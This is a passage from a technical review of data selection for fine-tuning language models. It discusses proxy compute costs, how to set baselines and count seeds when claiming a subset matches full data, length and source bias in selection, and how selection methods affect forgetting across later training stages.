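The formula assumes that training updates every parameter of the target. Training the target with LoRA skips part of the gradient calculation, so it needs roughly 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. A fully trained proxy then takes about 11% per pass instead of 7%.

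Choosing f can take more compute than scoring. A developer who fine-tunes the target on 10, 30 and 50% of the data uses 90% of the compute of a full fine-tune, and the proxy pass brings the total to 97%. If the developer instead searches with a 1.5B proxy, as Wu and colleagues did, and the 15 recipes keep half the pool on average, testing them takes about 1.6 times as much compute as one full fine-tune at 7B.

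### What "matches full data" means

To judge a subset chosen with a proxy, a developer would ideally compare it with several other ways of training the same target.

| Training data for the target | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | whether fine-tuning helped at all |
| Full pool, with its own tuned settings | what selection gains or loses |
| Several random subsets with equal tokens | whether the scores add anything |
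| Random subsets with the same mix of sources | whether the scores do more than balance the sources |
| A larger random subset with equal total compute | whether selection was worth its compute |
| A subset selected by the target itself | what the proxy loses |

None of the three transfer tests includes all of these comparisons. The one at equal total compute is the easiest to forget. If a 0.5B proxy makes one pass and the developer keeps 30% of the tokens, the fair comparison is with a random 37%. For the S2L procedure with one epoch of target training, it is with a random 80%.

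**Seeds.** A claim that two training sets perform equally well is weak if the experiment could only have detected a large difference. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and each method gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). Su and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.25 points on GSM8K. With three runs of each method, that gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so only differences of about 7 points or more would stand out clearly. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take at least 36 runs of each method. Averages over several benchmarks can vary much less between runs. When Wu and colleagues repeated one of the recipes from their 1.5B searches with three seeds, the four-benchmark average had a standard deviation of only 0.47.

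Confidence intervals can leave out this noise. Su and colleagues report that selection with reused gradients beat random choice by 12.2 points, with a 95% interval from 10.6 to 13.7. They explain that the interval covers only the choice of test questions. Their retraining experiment shows how much the training itself can vary.

Random baselines also need several draws. In the same study, random subsets scored 0.529, 0.282 and 0.355 with three seeds. A method that scored 0.45 would have been well below the first and well above the other two.

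The recipe search uses the same four benchmarks to choose the best of 15 subsets and to evaluate the winner, so some of the winner's lead will be luck. The recipe that scored 42.23 in the search averaged 41.61 when Wu and colleagues repeated it. That is still higher than the 38.83 from full-data training, but the full-data score was not selected as the best of 15.

On the four benchmarks used in the search, the selected subset beat the full data on all three models, by 1.8 to 3.7 points. The results were less consistent on two tests of graph problems that the search did not use. There the subset beat the full data by 3.2 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, but lost by 0.9 on Llama-3.2-1B.

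The apparent size of an advantage can also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues found that LESS did no better than random selection on Qwen3-8B when judged by held-out loss, and far worse than their own method. The two methods were nearly tied on MMLU, at 72.1% and 72.2%.

**Tokens, examples and steps.** "The same amount of data" can mean equal examples, equal tokens or equal training steps. Suppose a method keeps 30% of the examples, but they are on average 1.5 times as long as those in the whole pool. The subset then contains 45% of the tokens, and with one pass of a 0.5B proxy the total compute is 52% of full-data training instead of 37%. The main S2L experiments use equal training steps, which requires repeating the subset and saves no training compute.

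Length can also bias which examples are selected. When Su and colleagues used influence scores to select 1,000 examples without quotas, all were GSM8K problems and none came from Dolly. Most had prompts of about 30 to 70 tokens. Training on them gave an average accuracy of 0.263 on GSM8K, compared with 0.389 for random data, even though every selected example came from the target task's training set. To see whether length was responsible, they drew random examples with the same distribution of prompt lengths. Training on these gave an accuracy of 0.323. But the length-matched draw also contained more GSM8K problems than an ordinary random one (772 against 525 with the first seed), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of source.

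The quotas removed most of this bias. With the first seed, the selected prompts were longer on average than the random ones (69 tokens against 58), and with the second they were shorter (54 against 61). Selection beat random choice with both seeds, so longer prompts can't explain its lead.

A subset can beat the full pool because it is unusually good or because the full-data run went badly. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues report a utility of 0.694 for their 1,000 selected examples, 0.548 for all 50,000, and 0.549 for 1,000 random examples. A random sample has about the same mix of good and bad data as the pool, so training on 50 times as much similar data brought no improvement. The most likely explanation is that the training settings did not suit the larger set, perhaps because three epochs on 50,000 examples moved the model too far from its starting point. A lower learning rate or fewer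 epochs might have given a much stronger full-data result.

Developers should therefore tune the full-data run separately, as Wang, Wu and colleagues recommended for comparisons of pretraining datasets. As a simple check, they can also plot performance against the size of random subsets. If performance doesn't rise with subset size, beating the full pool is weak evidence that the selection method works.

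After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, Su and colleagues report lower accuracies than the published results for the original model. They attribute this to the conversational format of the training data and to a scoring rule that requires an exact answer within 256 tokens. Some of the differences in accuracy between their training subsets may therefore reflect whether the model learned the expected answer format. Testing the original model the same way would show how much of each score comes from learning mathematics.

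Selection methods often look weaker when compared with a well-chosen random baseline. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, training on the highest-loss examples gave worse results than training on random ones. Su and colleagues cite another large study, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2025), in which many methods also did worse than random selection.

### Effects on later training

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, on a different kind of data each time. Training on a selected subset could match full-data performance on the first task but leave the model harder to train on the second. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compared selection methods over five successive stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. At each stage, the methods selected 25% of the data using the model being trained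 rather than a smaller proxy.

The table gives averages over three seeds. "Next-stage learning" summarizes how well the model does early in the following stage. "Forgetting" is the average drop from the model's best earlier scores on previous stages. "Shifted tests" use questions that differ from the training data.

| Selection method | Current stage | Next-stage learning | Forgetting | Shifted tests |
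|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Largest or best-aligned gradients | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Highest rated quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 |
| Most diverse | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 |

Selecting data by gradients gave the best score on the current stage but the worst on everything else. Random selection gave the lowest score on the current stage but led to about half as much forgetting as gradient selection. Selecting for both usefulness and diversity kept most of the immediate gain and avoided most of the later harm.

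The earlier gradient approximation shows how this can happen. Suppose the current task's gradient is (1, 0) and the next task's is (0, 1). Subset A has an average gradient of (2, −1) and subset B has one of (2, 1). Training on either subset lowers the current task's loss by 2η, so a benchmark for that task can't distinguish them. But A raises the next task's loss by η, while B lowers it by η.

Yang and colleagues suggest that loss and gradient selection cause problems because they repeatedly choose examples that push the model in the same direction. They found that the most common direction accounted for 63% of the variation among gradients with gradient selection, compared with 31% with random data. They also tested a method that rewards coverage, penalizes repetition and favours examples that help with a small sample of possible future tasks. It had the best next-stage learning (0.67) and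 the least forgetting (3.9), with a current score of 61.4. The comparison somewhat favours this method because the others had no information about future tasks.

These numbers need independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues describe the model only as an open model of about 8 billion parameters, and they list candidate datasets without stating which ones they used. Their reference to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" also raises some doubt that all the results come from fine-tuning real language models.

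The concern also depends on the developer's plans. Yang and colleagues found that selecting data by loss or gradients could help the next training stage when it needed similar skills to the current one, and did the most harm when the two stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by safety. If the developer won't train the model again, next-stage learning doesn't matter, but forgetting and poor results on shifted tests still do.
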